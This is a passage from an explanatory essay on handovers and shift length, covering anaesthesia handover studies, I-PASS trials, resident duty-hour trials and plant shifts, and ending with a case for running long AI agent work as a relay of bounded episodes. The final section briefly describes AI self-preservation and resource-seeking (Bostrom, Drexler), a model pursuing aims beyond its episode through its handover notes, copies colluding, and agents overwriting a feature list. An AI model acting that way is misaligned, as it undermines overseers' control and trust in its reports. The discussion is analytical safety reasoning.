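The pooled figure of 1.44 cannot be an average of the results in the table, because it equals the highest of them, which comes from the smallest study. An equally weighted average of all eight would be about 1.07. The calculation may have used unadjusted figures for some studies. Zou and colleagues urge caution because the studies' results vary widely and only one study was randomised.

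The large American studies leave open the possibility of a smaller harm that HandiCAP could not have detected. The trial's confidence interval for the odds ratio reaches 1.10, just above the 1.08 and 1.09 in the table. If a handover raised the odds by 8%, a risk of 33% would become about 34.7%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 24,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. But an effect this small in patient records could also arise if the cases handed over were slightly harder in ways the records did not capture.

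If the harm is real, its size may depend on how well staff hand over. *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care*, by Saager and colleagues, reports that anaesthetists at the Cleveland Clinic followed no formal handover script and did not normally use checklists. Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist's *Quality Improvement Initiative Increased Patient Safety and Reduced Adverse Effects During Handovers* (2023) describes an American hospital that introduced a structured handover tool in 2019. Use of the tool rose from about 30% of handovers to about 90%, and the extra risk linked to handovers fell over the same period. The hospital did not assign the tool at random, so other changes there could have contributed to the fall. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Improving surgical patient outcomes* describes a later randomised trial, planned for 4,500 patients, that compares a similar tool with usual care.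 All its patients have at least one permanent handover, so the trial cannot show whether a handover is worse than none.

### When a new watcher helps

Let e be the chance that the watcher has missed or misjudged something important, q the chance that a newcomer would then spot it, and m the chance that the handover itself introduces a new error of the same seriousness. Leaving fatigue aside, a change of watcher reduces errors when

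e × q > m

If a newcomer spots 40% of existing errors and 2% of handovers introduce a new one, handovers remove more errors than they add only when the chance of an existing error is above 5%. In a routine operation that is going well, there may be almost no errors to find, but the handover can still lose information. A newcomer is more likely to help when the patient is getting worse and nobody can explain why. The net harm from a handover, h in the formula kL/2 + h/L, can therefore be positive for one handover and negative for the next, even between the same two people.

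A newcomer's chance of spotting an error depends on whether they can see the evidence. Anyone who checks an empty vaporiser can see that it is empty, but some dangers are apparent only to someone who knows what happened earlier. Cooper and Kamdar describe a 61-year-old man with a fine tube in his spine to drain fluid after surgery. An anaesthetist tried to pull it out, felt it stretch and stopped. A neurosurgeon advised trying again under general anaesthetic, and both doctors wrote the plan in the patient's notes. The next morning, all five anaesthetists on duty discussed it.

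Other operations overran, and the case slipped to the end of the day. The anaesthetist on call for the night saw "Spinal Drain Removal" on the schedule and asked the head anaesthetist whether she could take it. The head anaesthetist, who knew she had experience with these drains, just said yes. Without reading the notes, she pulled on the tube while the patient was awake, and it broke. The neurosurgeon had to operate to remove the piece left inside, but the patient suffered no major lasting harm.

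The on-call anaesthetist did not share her colleagues' assumptions, but she made her own, that this was a routine removal. Her one clue was that doctors do not usually remove such drains in an operating theatre. Asking why this one was on the schedule might have led her to the plan. A newcomer is more useful with enough experience to recognise what looks odd, enough time to ask about it, and a predecessor who is still there to answer.

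A team can also bring in a newcomer without a handover. If an anaesthetist cannot explain a falling blood pressure, a colleague can come and look while the first anaesthetist stays. The colleague may still accept the wrong explanation, but the person who knows what has already been tried remains with the patient.

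## Whether a structured handover reduces harm: the I-PASS studies in hospitals

Hospitals can't avoid handovers because doctors work in shifts, so many have tried to make them safer by giving each one the same structure. The best-studied method is I-PASS, which a group of paediatricians published in 2012. Its letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. Christopher Landrigan, one of the developers, says in *I-PASS Reduces Harm and Improves Communication* that harmful errors fall by 30% to 50% in almost any hospital that introduces it effectively, but randomised trials have not confirmed this.

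### One patient, five elements

*Tool: I-PASS*, from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes the content of each element. The table applies the tool to an invented patient, a six-year-old girl with asthma whose doctor goes off duty at 8 p.m.

| Element | What happens at the handover | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | The outgoing doctor calls her a "watcher", meaning that she is steady but could get worse. | The sickest patients getting lost in a long list |
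| Patient summary | She came in at 2 p.m. with an asthma attack. She first needed her inhaler every hour and now needs it every three. | The incoming doctor not knowing which way she is heading |
| Action list | The incoming doctor is to examine her at 10 p.m. and check a blood result at 11 p.m. | Each doctor assuming that the other will do it |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If she needs the inhaler again within two hours, the incoming doctor should examine her at once and call a senior colleague. | A slow response to a change that the outgoing doctor could have foreseen |
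| Synthesis by the receiver | The incoming doctor sums up, asks questions and repeats the jobs to be done. | A misunderstanding that neither doctor has noticed |

In the contingency plan, the outgoing doctor passes on a judgement as well as facts. That doctor has watched the girl for six hours and knows what a relapse would look like, while the incoming doctor may first meet her when a nurse calls at 3 a.m. But a plan covers only foreseen problems, and a doctor told to expect worsening asthma may be slower to consider another illness.

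The final step, often called a read-back, catches misunderstandings. Suppose the incoming doctor says she will call for help if the girl needs her inhaler within one hour. The outgoing doctor can correct this to two hours. But a read-back can't recover information that the outgoing doctor forgot to mention, such as the girl's drug allergy. The fixed headings offer some protection against omissions, but a heading for unfinished jobs only prompts the doctor to think about them, and they may still forget one.

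### The study in nine hospitals

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested I-PASS with residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) in nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada. Each hospital collected data for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, then collected data for another six months at the same time of year as the first six. The hospitals started in three waves between January 2011 and May 2013, and the study covered 10,740 admissions.

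At each hospital, a research nurse checked the ward's medical records five days a week, collected incident reports and asked the ward nurses about errors. Residents also reported errors in a survey after each shift. Two doctors then classified every suspected incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the programme. They counted harm caused by an error as a preventable adverse event, and harm from treatment without any error as a non-preventable one.

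| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 | Not significant |
| All errors except medication errors | 12.5 | 7.7 | −39% |

Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient with I-PASS, up from 2.4, and residents spent as much time with patients as before. AHRQ's patient safety website, PSNet, called I-PASS the "gold standard" for clinical handovers.

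The study had no control group, so errors might have fallen without the programme. The hospitals started at different times, which makes it less likely that a single outside event explains the fall. The rate of non-preventable events stayed steady, and it should have dropped too if the nurses had become less thorough. But the nurses knew whether the programme had begun, and the two reviewing doctors agreed only 72% of the time on whether an event was preventable.

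Results also varied widely between hospitals. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine, and at two of the others the rate rose slightly. Two hospitals began with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions, far above the rest, and they account for much of the overall fall. The published counts for the other seven give a combined reduction of 13%. Leaving out the hospitals with the most room for improvement is a harsh test, but a hospital with an ordinary error rate should probably expect a reduction of less than 23%. Handovers became more complete at all nine hospitals, including the three where errors did not clearly fall, so better handovers did not reliably lead to fewer errors.

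### The programme in 32 hospitals

The developers then took I-PASS beyond paediatrics. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, report on 20 academic and 12 community hospitals that adopted it between 2015 and 2017 with coaching from outside mentors. The share of spoken handovers observed by senior doctors that usually or always included all five elements rose from 20% before the programme to 66% afterwards. For written handovers, the share rose from 10% to 74%. The residents knew when a senior doctor was watching, so their unobserved handovers may have been less complete.

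This time the researchers asked residents each month how many of their patients had come to harm because of a poor handover, rather than searching medical records for errors. Reports of major harm fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per resident per year, and reports of minor harm from 17.5 to 9.3, a 47% reduction in each.

This evidence is weaker than the 2014 study's. Only 59% of the surveys came back, and the residents knew that the programme was supposed to reduce the harm they were reporting. The researchers also chose the hospitals from 80 applicants, partly for their institutional support. Six authors own shares in a company that trains hospitals in handovers, although they designed the study before the company existed and left the analysis to statisticians with no involvement in the company.

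### Four randomised trials

In *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions*, McCarthy, Motala and colleagues (2025) reviewed a decade of research on handovers within hospital units. They found eight before-and-after studies of I-PASS or its forerunner, with mixed results. Reported errors fell by more than half on one family medicine ward but rose from 6 to 10 on another.

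Harmful errors fell by 38% at seven hospitals that tried a version of I-PASS involving patients' families, but non-preventable adverse events also fell, by 59%, over the same period. In the 2014 study these events had stayed stable, which supported its findings, so their fall here suggests that something besides communication had changed.

The review also found four randomised trials:

| Setting | Method | Result with the method, against without it |
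|---|---|---|
| Six children's intensive care units, Argentina | I-PASS | 60.4 preventable adverse events per 1,000 patient-days, against 60.4 |
| Eight adult intensive care units, United States | Adapted I-PASS | 3.5 days on a ventilator, against 4.3; no significant effect on patients' outcomes |
| General medical wards, Canada | Two other mnemonics | Preventable adverse events in 0.8% of patients, against 1.5%; medical errors in 4.8%, against 4.1% |
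| Seven intensive care wards, Germany | A checklist called ISBAR3 | No significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions |

The Canadian trial had 1,168 patients. If its two groups were about equal in size, each of those differences is roughly four patients, too few to mean much.

The Argentine trial came closest to repeating the 2014 study, because the hospitals introduced the whole programme and the researchers looked for preventable harm in medical records. The units switched to I-PASS in a random order. Handovers became more complete, but preventable harm did not change. The ratio of the harm rate with I-PASS to the rate without it was 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.34, so a reduction of up to about a quarter remains possible.

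A rough calculation from the 2014 counts gives a ratio of 0.70, with an interval from about 0.58 to 0.85. The two intervals overlap between 0.74 and 0.85, so a true reduction of 15% to 26% would be compatible with both studies, but one of 30% or more would not. The comparison is imperfect because nurses in intensive care watch patients so closely that they may notice what a handover missed.

McCarthy and colleagues' review for AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV* concludes with moderate certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and harm. Based on study design alone, the certainty would have been rated low. The reviewers raised it partly because they had good theoretical reasons to expect a benefit, and partly because similar methods had worked in fields such as air travel. The second reason is weak for handovers, because the British air traffic trial of a checklist was too short to show whether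 the checklist prevented incidents.

The reviewers also argue that outcomes such as deaths and length of stay are too insensitive to reveal the benefit of a better handover. This is a reasonable explanation for the American and German results, but it doesn't explain the Argentine one.

### SBAR and newer methods

AHRQ searched for research on 12 handover tools and found studies from more than one setting for only two, I-PASS and SBAR. Nurses use SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation) at shift changes and when they call a doctor about a patient who is getting worse. Unlike I-PASS, it has no separate step for a read-back, though some variants add one.

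AHRQ rates the evidence for SBAR as low-certainty. One of the reviews it relies on found no benefit in a third of the studies. Another found that training improved people's use of SBAR greatly in classrooms but only slightly to moderately on wards. In *Structured patient handovers* (2018), NICE, which issues guidance to England's health service, recommended structured handovers based partly on its committee members' own experience, although it rated all the clinical evidence as very low quality. It did not recommend a particular model, and warned that a structure could become a box-ticking exercise.

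Newer studies have the same weakness as the older ones. *A Surgical Handover System for Patient Physiology and Safety* (Ryan, Lynn and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a handover method that starts with the sickest patients and ends with a summary by the receiving team. At the two Dublin hospitals studied, junior doctors reported a safety problem linked to handover on 4.6% of days, down from 19.7%. The share of patients whose vital signs had improved after 24 hours rose from 20.0% to 26.8%, but deaths, transfers to intensive care and length of stay did not change.

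The vital signs are a more objective measure than the doctors' reports. However, the patients from before the change came in between May and November, and those from after it came in between December and April. The researchers also excluded 29% of the later patients and 23% of the earlier ones, mostly because their charts were missing or too short.

*Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients* reports that errors fell from 18.0% of handovers to 6.8%, again compared with an earlier period. The hospital had introduced an electronic form and an early warning score along with SBAR, so the study can't show which of them helped. In audits of I-PASS in Sudan, such as *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, doctors covered its elements more often after training. This is evidence that the method can work in hospitals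 with few resources, but covering the elements more often doesn't necessarily prevent harm.

### The mnemonic and the rest of the programme

The 2014 study tested the mnemonic as part of a larger programme. Residents attended a two-hour workshop that also taught general teamwork skills, followed by an hour of role play. Senior doctors watched handovers and gave feedback, and the hospitals built the mnemonic's five headings into their written handover documents and ran a publicity campaign. Every hospital introduced all of these together, so the study can't separate their effects.

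An earlier study by the same group, published in 2013, suggests that the choice of mnemonic matters little. After one children's hospital adopted a different mnemonic, SIGNOUT?, errors fell by 46%, from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions. As part of the same programme, the hospital also trained residents, moved handovers to a quiet room and brought the team together for a single handover.

The German trial comes closest to testing structure by itself. Doctors got a handover checklist on a tablet with only brief instructions. In the comparison periods they used the same tablet with a checklist on topics such as vaccination and insurance, so the novelty of the device could not explain any difference. The handover checklist did not improve patients' outcomes. With 1,038 admissions, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it provides no evidence that a checklist alone reduces deaths.

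The kinds of error that fell in the 2014 study also suggest that the wider programme contributed to the reduction. Medication errors barely changed, while all other errors together fell by 39%. If better handovers were the only cause, poor handovers must have caused at least 39% of those other errors, and more if some poor handovers remained. This is possible, but teamwork training could also have prevented errors unrelated to a change of shift. Errors in taking a patient's history or carrying out a physical examination fell from 43 to none. Better handovers are unlikely to explain why these errors disappeared completely, and the result may partly reflect how the researchers found or classified them.

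The evidence is stronger that structure makes handovers more complete. Nearly every study that measured completeness found an improvement, including the randomised trial in Argentina. A 2016 meta-analysis, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (2017), also found that standard formats led staff to pass on more information, although some omissions persisted.

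*Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls maintaining compliance the most evident limitation of I-PASS, and cites a hospital where an electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96%. But declining compliance can't explain every disappointing result. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found that surgical teams still followed the format much more closely 18 months after its introduction than before it, but their patients had no fewer readmissions, infections or blood clots.

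## Fewer long shifts or more short ones: trials of doctors' working hours

Limits on doctors' hours come closest to a direct test of how to divide a watch. The I-PASS studies changed the handover but not the length of shifts. The German anaesthesia trial added a handover, but mostly to operations too short to cause exhaustion. When a hospital replaces 28-hour shifts with 16-hour ones, its doctors get more rest but hand over patients more often, and researchers can see whether the patients do better or worse overall.

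Most of the research comes from the United States and concerns residents, who have traditionally stayed in the hospital for 24 hours or more at a time. First-year residents, called interns, typically work the longest hours.

### The American rules of 2003, 2011 and 2017

In July 2003 the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits residency programmes, set national limits of 80 hours a week and 24 hours at a stretch for residents, plus up to six hours for certain duties. Tired doctors had been a public concern since the 1980s, and according to the campaign group Public Citizen, the ACGME acted to forestall regulation and legislation. Public Citizen thought the limits were weak because programmes could average weekly hours over four weeks and faced no fines for breaking the rules.

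In 2008, the National Academy of Medicine advised that residents should work no more than 16 hours without sleep, and that hospitals should pay for enough staff if they cut hours. The ACGME adopted a 16-hour limit in 2011, but only for interns. It set no firm limit on the number of patients per doctor, and hospitals got no money for extra staff.

The ACGME dropped the 16-hour limit in 2017, so interns could again work shifts of 24 to 28 hours. Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, attribute the reversal to evidence that the limit had disrupted teams, added handovers and made rosters less flexible. The reversal also followed a large trial in which surgical patients did no worse when residents could work longer shifts. European rules are much stricter. They have limited doctors to 48 hours a week since 2009, and shifts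 last at most about 13 hours.

### Four interns instead of three

Christopher Landrigan, who later helped to develop I-PASS, led a randomised trial of shorter shifts in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004, *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*). Under the traditional schedule, three interns shared each unit and each stayed overnight every third night, working up to 34 hours at a stretch. The new schedule split the long shift between two interns, one working from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and the other from 9 p.m. until 1 p.m. the next day. This added a handover every evening, and the shifts overlapped by an hour to allow time for it.

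Each intern worked both schedules, one in each unit, as assigned at random. Doctors followed the interns day and night and recorded suspected errors. Two other doctors, who did not know which schedule the interns were on, then classified each suspected error. An error was serious if it harmed a patient or could easily have done so.

| Per 1,000 patient-days | Traditional schedule | Shorter shifts |
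|---|---|---|
| Serious errors by interns | 136.0 | 100.1 |
| Serious diagnostic errors by interns | 18.6 | 3.3 |
| Preventable harm involving interns | 20.9 | 16.5 |
| Serious errors by anyone in the unit | 193.2 | 158.4 |
| Preventable harm involving anyone in the unit | 38.6 | 38.5 |

Interns made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule than on the new one. On the new schedule, they slept nearly an hour more each day and had fewer lapses of attention. The error rate among senior staff did not rise, so the interns had not simply passed the risky work to them.

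The evidence about harm is much weaker. Nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors caught about half of the interns' serious errors before they reached a patient, and neither difference in preventable harm was statistically significant. The trial was too small to settle the question, since it had only an 11% chance of detecting a 25% difference in the harm involving interns. The doctors who observed the interns also knew which schedule the interns were working, which could have influenced what they recorded.

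The new schedule did better even though its handovers were often poor. The researchers designed a form for the evening handover, but the interns never fully adopted it, and some teams did not hand over properly every night. Night interns often did not know the history of patients admitted during the day, and sometimes described those patients badly on the morning round. If the trial's result is right, losing this information did less damage than keeping an intern on duty for more than 24 hours.

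The hospital also added a fourth intern to cover the shorter shifts. Three interns working 77 to 81 hours a week provide 231 to 243 hours, and four working 60 to 63 hours provide 240 to 252, so each intern on duty had about the same number of patients on either schedule. If three interns had worked the shorter hours, each would have had over a quarter more patients on average. Landrigan and colleagues warned that any cut in hours must increase either the doctors' workload or the number of handovers, and that both can lead to errors.

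Two earlier studies had suggested this. At one hospital, residents made fewer errors after a new schedule cut their hours and reduced how often senior residents covered patients they did not know. After New York State cut residents' hours, doctors covered for each other more often, and complications increased. Both studies compared results before and after the change, so neither could separate the effect of shorter hours from the effect of the change in cover.

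### Longer shifts that were "not inferior"

Two much larger trials tested the 16-hour rule itself. In both, some programmes followed the 2011 rules, while others could ignore the limits on shift length and on rest between shifts as long as residents worked no more than 80 hours a week.

The FIRST trial covered 117 surgical programmes in 2014 and 2015. According to *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training*, 9.1% of patients in the flexible programmes died or had a serious complication within 30 days, compared with 9.0% in the standard programmes. Residents on flexible hours were less likely to think the rules harmed continuity of care and patient safety, but more likely to think the rules harmed their lives outside work.

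The iCOMPARE trial assigned 63 internal medicine programmes to flexible or standard duty-hour rules for 2015–16. Its main measure was the change from the previous year in deaths within 30 days of admission. Silber, Bellini and colleagues (2019) report in *Patient Safety Outcomes Under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* that the death rate fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. They concluded that flexible hours were "noninferior".

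"Non-inferior" has a narrower meaning than "no worse". In an ordinary trial, researchers assume that two arrangements have the same effect and look for evidence of a difference. If the trial is too small, they may miss a real one. In a non-inferiority trial, they first decide how much worse the new arrangement could be and still be acceptable. They then assume that it is at least that much worse and look for evidence against that assumption.

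In iCOMPARE, the limit was 1 percentage point. Death rates improved by about 0.4 points more in the standard programmes than in the flexible ones, a difference that could also be due to chance. The upper end of the confidence interval was 0.93 points, so flexible hours narrowly passed, but the result still allows for up to nine extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Flexible hours did not pass the same test for readmissions within 30 days or for long hospital stays, and AHRQ PSNet's *Patient safety outcomes under flexible and standard resident duty-hour rules* (2019) notes that both were slightly more common in the flexible programmes.

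The trial also changed fatigue very little. According to HealthDay (2019), interns slept an average of 6.85 hours a day in the flexible programmes and 7.03 hours in the standard ones. The difference was 11 minutes, compared with nearly an hour in Boston. The 16-hour limit applied only to interns, so more senior residents could work long shifts in both groups. iCOMPARE is good evidence that relaxing this rule did not cause a large rise in deaths. It provides much less evidence on whether a doctor is as safe in the 27th hour of a shift as in the tenth.

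The choice of outcome may also help explain why these trials and the Boston one seem to disagree. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* (2014) warns against equating errors that have no consequences with harm or death. An intern who orders ten times the right dose has made a serious error, even if a nurse notices and the patient is never in danger. Shorter shifts could therefore prevent many errors without measurably reducing deaths, particularly in hospitals where other staff are good at catching mistakes.

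### When shorter shifts brought more errors

Landrigan's group then repeated the Boston experiment in six children's intensive care units across the United States. This trial, called ROSTERS, ran from 2013 to 2017, covered 7,099 admissions, and was published in 2020. Each unit spent eight months of data collection on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with shifts of 16 hours or less, in random order. The researchers expected the shorter shifts to reduce errors.

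| | Shifts of 24 hours or more | Shifts of 16 hours or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Hours slept per week | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Serious errors by residents per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |

Residents made serious errors 53% more often on the shorter shifts (95% confidence interval 37% to 72%), after adjustment for the hospital and the period. Residents on these shifts had slept more and done better on tests of attention, so greater fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

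The number of patients handed over each evening rose in all six units, but errors rose in three, stayed about the same in two and fell by 76% in the sixth. If extra handovers were the main cause of the increases, it is hard to see why the sixth unit improved so much. Its handovers might have been far better than the others', but the researchers found no obvious sign of this.

Workload fits the pattern better. This time the trial did not add a doctor to each unit to make up for the shorter hours, and the number of patients per resident rose by 31%. Errors rose only in the three units that already had the most patients per resident, and fell only in the unit with the fewest. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* therefore identifies patient load as a key factor.

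Workload is a confounder here because it changed along with shift length and can itself cause errors. In ROSTERS, the estimated effect of shorter shifts depended on how researchers adjusted for workload. When they treated the number of patients per resident as a continuous variable, shorter shifts were associated with 46% fewer errors. When they grouped workloads into four bands, shorter shifts were associated with 26% fewer errors, but with three bands the estimate was 32% more. Six hospitals provide too few combinations of workload and shift length to separate their effects.

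The adjusted figures estimate the effect of shorter shifts if each doctor's workload stayed the same, which is relevant to a hospital that can hire more doctors. A hospital with a fixed number of doctors cannot shorten its shifts without giving each doctor more patients, so the unadjusted 53% increase may be the better guide to the risk, at least for units that are already busy.

### A hundred more studies

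Daitch and colleagues reviewed research up to January 2024 and found 108 studies, eight of them randomised trials. When they pooled all the studies with usable figures, shifts of 16 hours or less were associated with 16% lower odds of patient death within 30 days. But in the two randomised trials that measured deaths, shorter shifts did not reduce them (risk ratio 1.02).

The randomised result is more convincing because most of the other studies compared patients before and after a change in the rules, while hospital care was also improving for other reasons. When the researchers left out studies that spanned more than five years, the apparent benefit of shorter shifts outside surgery disappeared. They also had to use unadjusted figures throughout. Complications were no more or less common with shorter shifts.

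Shorter hours may benefit doctors more than their patients. After the 2011 rules took effect, interns had 24% fewer car crashes and over 40% fewer needle-stick and similar injuries. In a randomised trial, emergency doctors did worse on cognitive tests after a 24-hour shift but not after a 14-hour night shift. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education* reports a British study in which doctors who worked no more than 48 hours a week were less likely to make errors than a group who worked up to 56.

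Some Israeli hospitals have recently cut residents' shifts from 26 hours to 19. Daitch and colleagues recommend that future reforms start at different times in different hospitals, in random order, as I-PASS did in Argentina, so that researchers can separate the effect of the reform from the general improvement in care. Such a trial would also need to keep the number of patients per doctor steady to avoid the difficulty in ROSTERS.

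### Eight or twelve hours in a plant

Process plants face the same choice over a much narrower range of shift lengths. Moving from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts removes a third of the handovers and improves continuity, but operators work more hours while tired.

Wilkinson and Lardner also point out that if the watch changes at seven in the morning and seven in the evening, shift crews seldom overlap with the managers, engineers and maintenance planners who work ordinary days. The crews have fewer chances to talk to these day staff directly and have to rely more on logs. A plant that reduces the number of handovers between shifts can therefore worsen communication between shift crews and day staff.

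A rough calculation shows how much harm handovers would have to do for 12-hour shifts to be the safer choice. Let s be the share of incidents that handovers cause under 8-hour shifts, and let r be the proportion by which longer hours increase all other incidents. Twelve-hour shifts prevent a third of the handover incidents, so the two rosters are equally safe when

s/3 = r(1 − s)

Matre and colleagues estimated a 24% increase in risk for shifts of more than 12 hours. With r = 0.24, s is 42%, so the longer shifts would be safer only if handovers caused more than this share of all incidents. Their confidence interval runs from an 11% to a 40% increase, which gives values of s from 25% to 55%.

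These shares look high for a plant with steady operation and good handovers. They are more plausible during a long maintenance job, when much of the equipment is in pieces and the incoming crew cannot see what state it is in. The calculation assumes that every handover carries the same risk, and it uses an uncertain figure based mainly on injuries. The shares at a real plant might be higher or lower, which fits HSE's finding that neither shift length has a clear advantage.

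### The last hour of a shift

Information can go missing when one watcher replaces another. A fixed end to the shift also changes how people work before the handover begins. In *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, Chan (2018) studied emergency doctors, who take on new patients throughout a shift but want to go home soon after it ends.

As the end of their shift approached, the doctors accepted fewer patients. They also spent less time on the patients they accepted, and those patients' care cost the hospital more. For instance, a doctor who is about to leave might order a scan for a stomach ache or admit the patient to a ward, rather than wait an hour to see whether the pain settles.

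Departing doctors could leave new patients to a colleague who had already arrived if the overlap between shifts was long, but if it was short, they had to take more of these patients and hurried their care. Chan estimates that, in the hour after they would normally have finished, doctors were willing to use hospital resources worth more than six times their market wage to protect their own time.

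Chan concludes that the doctors cut back on new patients late in the shift by about as much as was best for the hospital, given that they wanted to leave on time. If a manager had treated this as shirking and made them accept more patients late in the shift, they would have rushed more of them.

These findings give managers another reason to pay for overlapping shifts, even if the two doctors hardly speak to each other, because one can stop taking new cases while the other starts. They are also a reason against very short shifts, because the slower intake and hurried decisions then affect a larger part of the day.

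The effect probably differs in a control room, because an operator cannot decline an alarm the way a doctor can decline a patient. An operator near the end of a shift can still put off investigating a doubtful reading, or apply a quick fix and leave the cause for someone else to find. At Buncefield, supervisors repeatedly freed the sticking gauge without finding out why it stuck, though nobody has shown that they did this more often towards the end of a shift.

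### Why no single length emerges

The trials tested different changes. In Boston, researchers replaced shifts of up to 34 hours with shifts of about 16 and added a doctor. ROSTERS tested a similar change, but the doctors' workload rose. FIRST and iCOMPARE tested a rule that permitted long shifts without requiring them. None of these trials compared 8-hour shifts with 12-hour shifts, so a plant manager cannot use them to choose between the two, and a hospital can learn from them only about shifts that most other industries would consider extremely long.

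Small differences between schedules would also be hard to detect. In the shift-length model, if the best shift were 20 hours, 28-hour shifts would do only about 3% more damage than 16-hour ones. Deaths are an even less sensitive measure, since most patients who die in hospital do not die because a doctor was tired or badly briefed. A trial could therefore find no difference between 16 and 28 hours because the best length lies between them, and the extra fatigue of the longer shifts does about as much damage as the extra handovers of the shorter ones. It could equally find no difference because shift length matters little when other staff catch most of the errors.

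The best shift length also depends on how many people share the work, which the model leaves out. Based on the Boston evidence, an intensive care unit that can add a fourth intern has good reason to end 24-hour shifts. A unit that would have to give each doctor more patients may make more errors with shorter shifts, as three of the ROSTERS units did, even though its doctors are better rested.

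## The case for running standing AI work as a relay of bounded episodes

Hospitals limit shifts because doctors tire, whereas developers who divide an AI agent's standing job do so mainly because its context window is finite. A watch with no end will eventually fill a window of any size. In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Addy Osmani points out that even a window of a million tokens (words or parts of words) fills up, and that no window now planned would hold a 24-hour run.

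Some people also think a system that finishes a defined job and stops is safer than one that carries on. But a single continuing agent never has to explain the job to a successor.

### Drexler's argument for bounded tasks

The safety argument predates today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that highly capable AI could consist of many services that deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", rather than a single agent with long-term goals.

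Drexler was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that AIs with very different goals might all try to stay in operation, become more intelligent and acquire resources, because doing so would help them pursue almost any long-term goal. Drexler replied that this applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system whose whole task is to translate one sentence gains nothing from existing next year, however intelligent it is. Any effort it made to secure its future would be wasted, and developers can train it not to make that effort.

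A task can have a narrow subject and still be unbounded. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky observing, around 1990, that the goal of playing the best possible chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. "Protect this network" is open-ended in the same way, while "Read the last hour's logs and report anything suspicious within ten minutes" limits both scope and time. Drexler counts monitoring the quality of a service among the naturally bounded tasks, so on his view a series of short jobs could maintain a continuous watch.

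A relay only partly meets his conditions, because a time limit ends the run without determining what the system aims at. If training left a model with an aim that extended beyond its own episode, the model could still pursue that aim through what it wrote for its successor.

Drexler also sees a safety benefit in using fixed copies of a system that keep no memory from one problem to the next. Such copies make "history-blind, single-move decisions", so it is harder for them to collude. Handover notes remove some of this protection, because the more information each episode passes on, the more the relay resembles the continuing agent it was supposed to replace.

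Drexler accepts that a large system of services could still drift towards preserving itself and gaining resources, much as an economy does, without any part planning this. He also says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study. He gives a reason to expect bounded systems to accumulate less influence, but doesn't estimate how much less.

### What a continuing agent keeps

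An agent that stays on the job can notice patterns that develop over weeks. Supervisors on separate shifts at Buncefield missed one such pattern, the repeated sticking of the tank gauge.

*EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 tasks from ByteDance, offers some evidence that unbroken experience helps. Agents worked for at least 12 hours on jobs such as software engineering and scientific modelling, with feedback on what they submitted. They did better with continuous experience than with independent restarts, and a longer context window helped them retain what they had learned. But a relay should lose less than this comparison suggests, because it passes on some of the earlier experience, whereas an independent restart discards all of it.

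A continuing agent can't retain everything either, because it has to summarise or delete something once its context window is full. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that it is hard to know which details later steps will need. The outgoing operators on Piper Alpha had the same difficulty.

Anthropic's solution is to store the complete log of events outside the context window. The agent can reread any part of the log, and if the software running it crashes, a new copy can resume from the last event. A relay can use the same log, which narrows the difference between the two arrangements. In either case, the agent will look for missing information only if it suspects that something is missing.

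### Engineers who remember nothing

Anthropic compared agents to engineers working in shifts in a November 2025 post, *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and controls its sessions. The post describes one set-up session followed by many working sessions.

In its notes on a talk, the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) describes how the set-up agent turns a short request, such as one for a copy of the messaging service Slack, into a list of features, a progress file and a start-up script. The agent also creates a version history so that later sessions can inspect or undo each change to the code. The feature list has more than 200 entries, according to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a site with notes on the post.

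Each working session starts by reading the progress file and the version history and checking that the software still runs. The agent then builds one feature, tests it in a web browser as a user would, saves the change and marks the feature as passing in the feature list. It is allowed to edit only that mark. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text, though the format cannot prevent this.

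Anthropic designed the routine around particular failures. The table also draws on a guide by the training school JR Academy.

| Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|
| An agent attempts the whole product and runs out of context, leaving half-built code that it has not documented. | Each session takes on one feature. |
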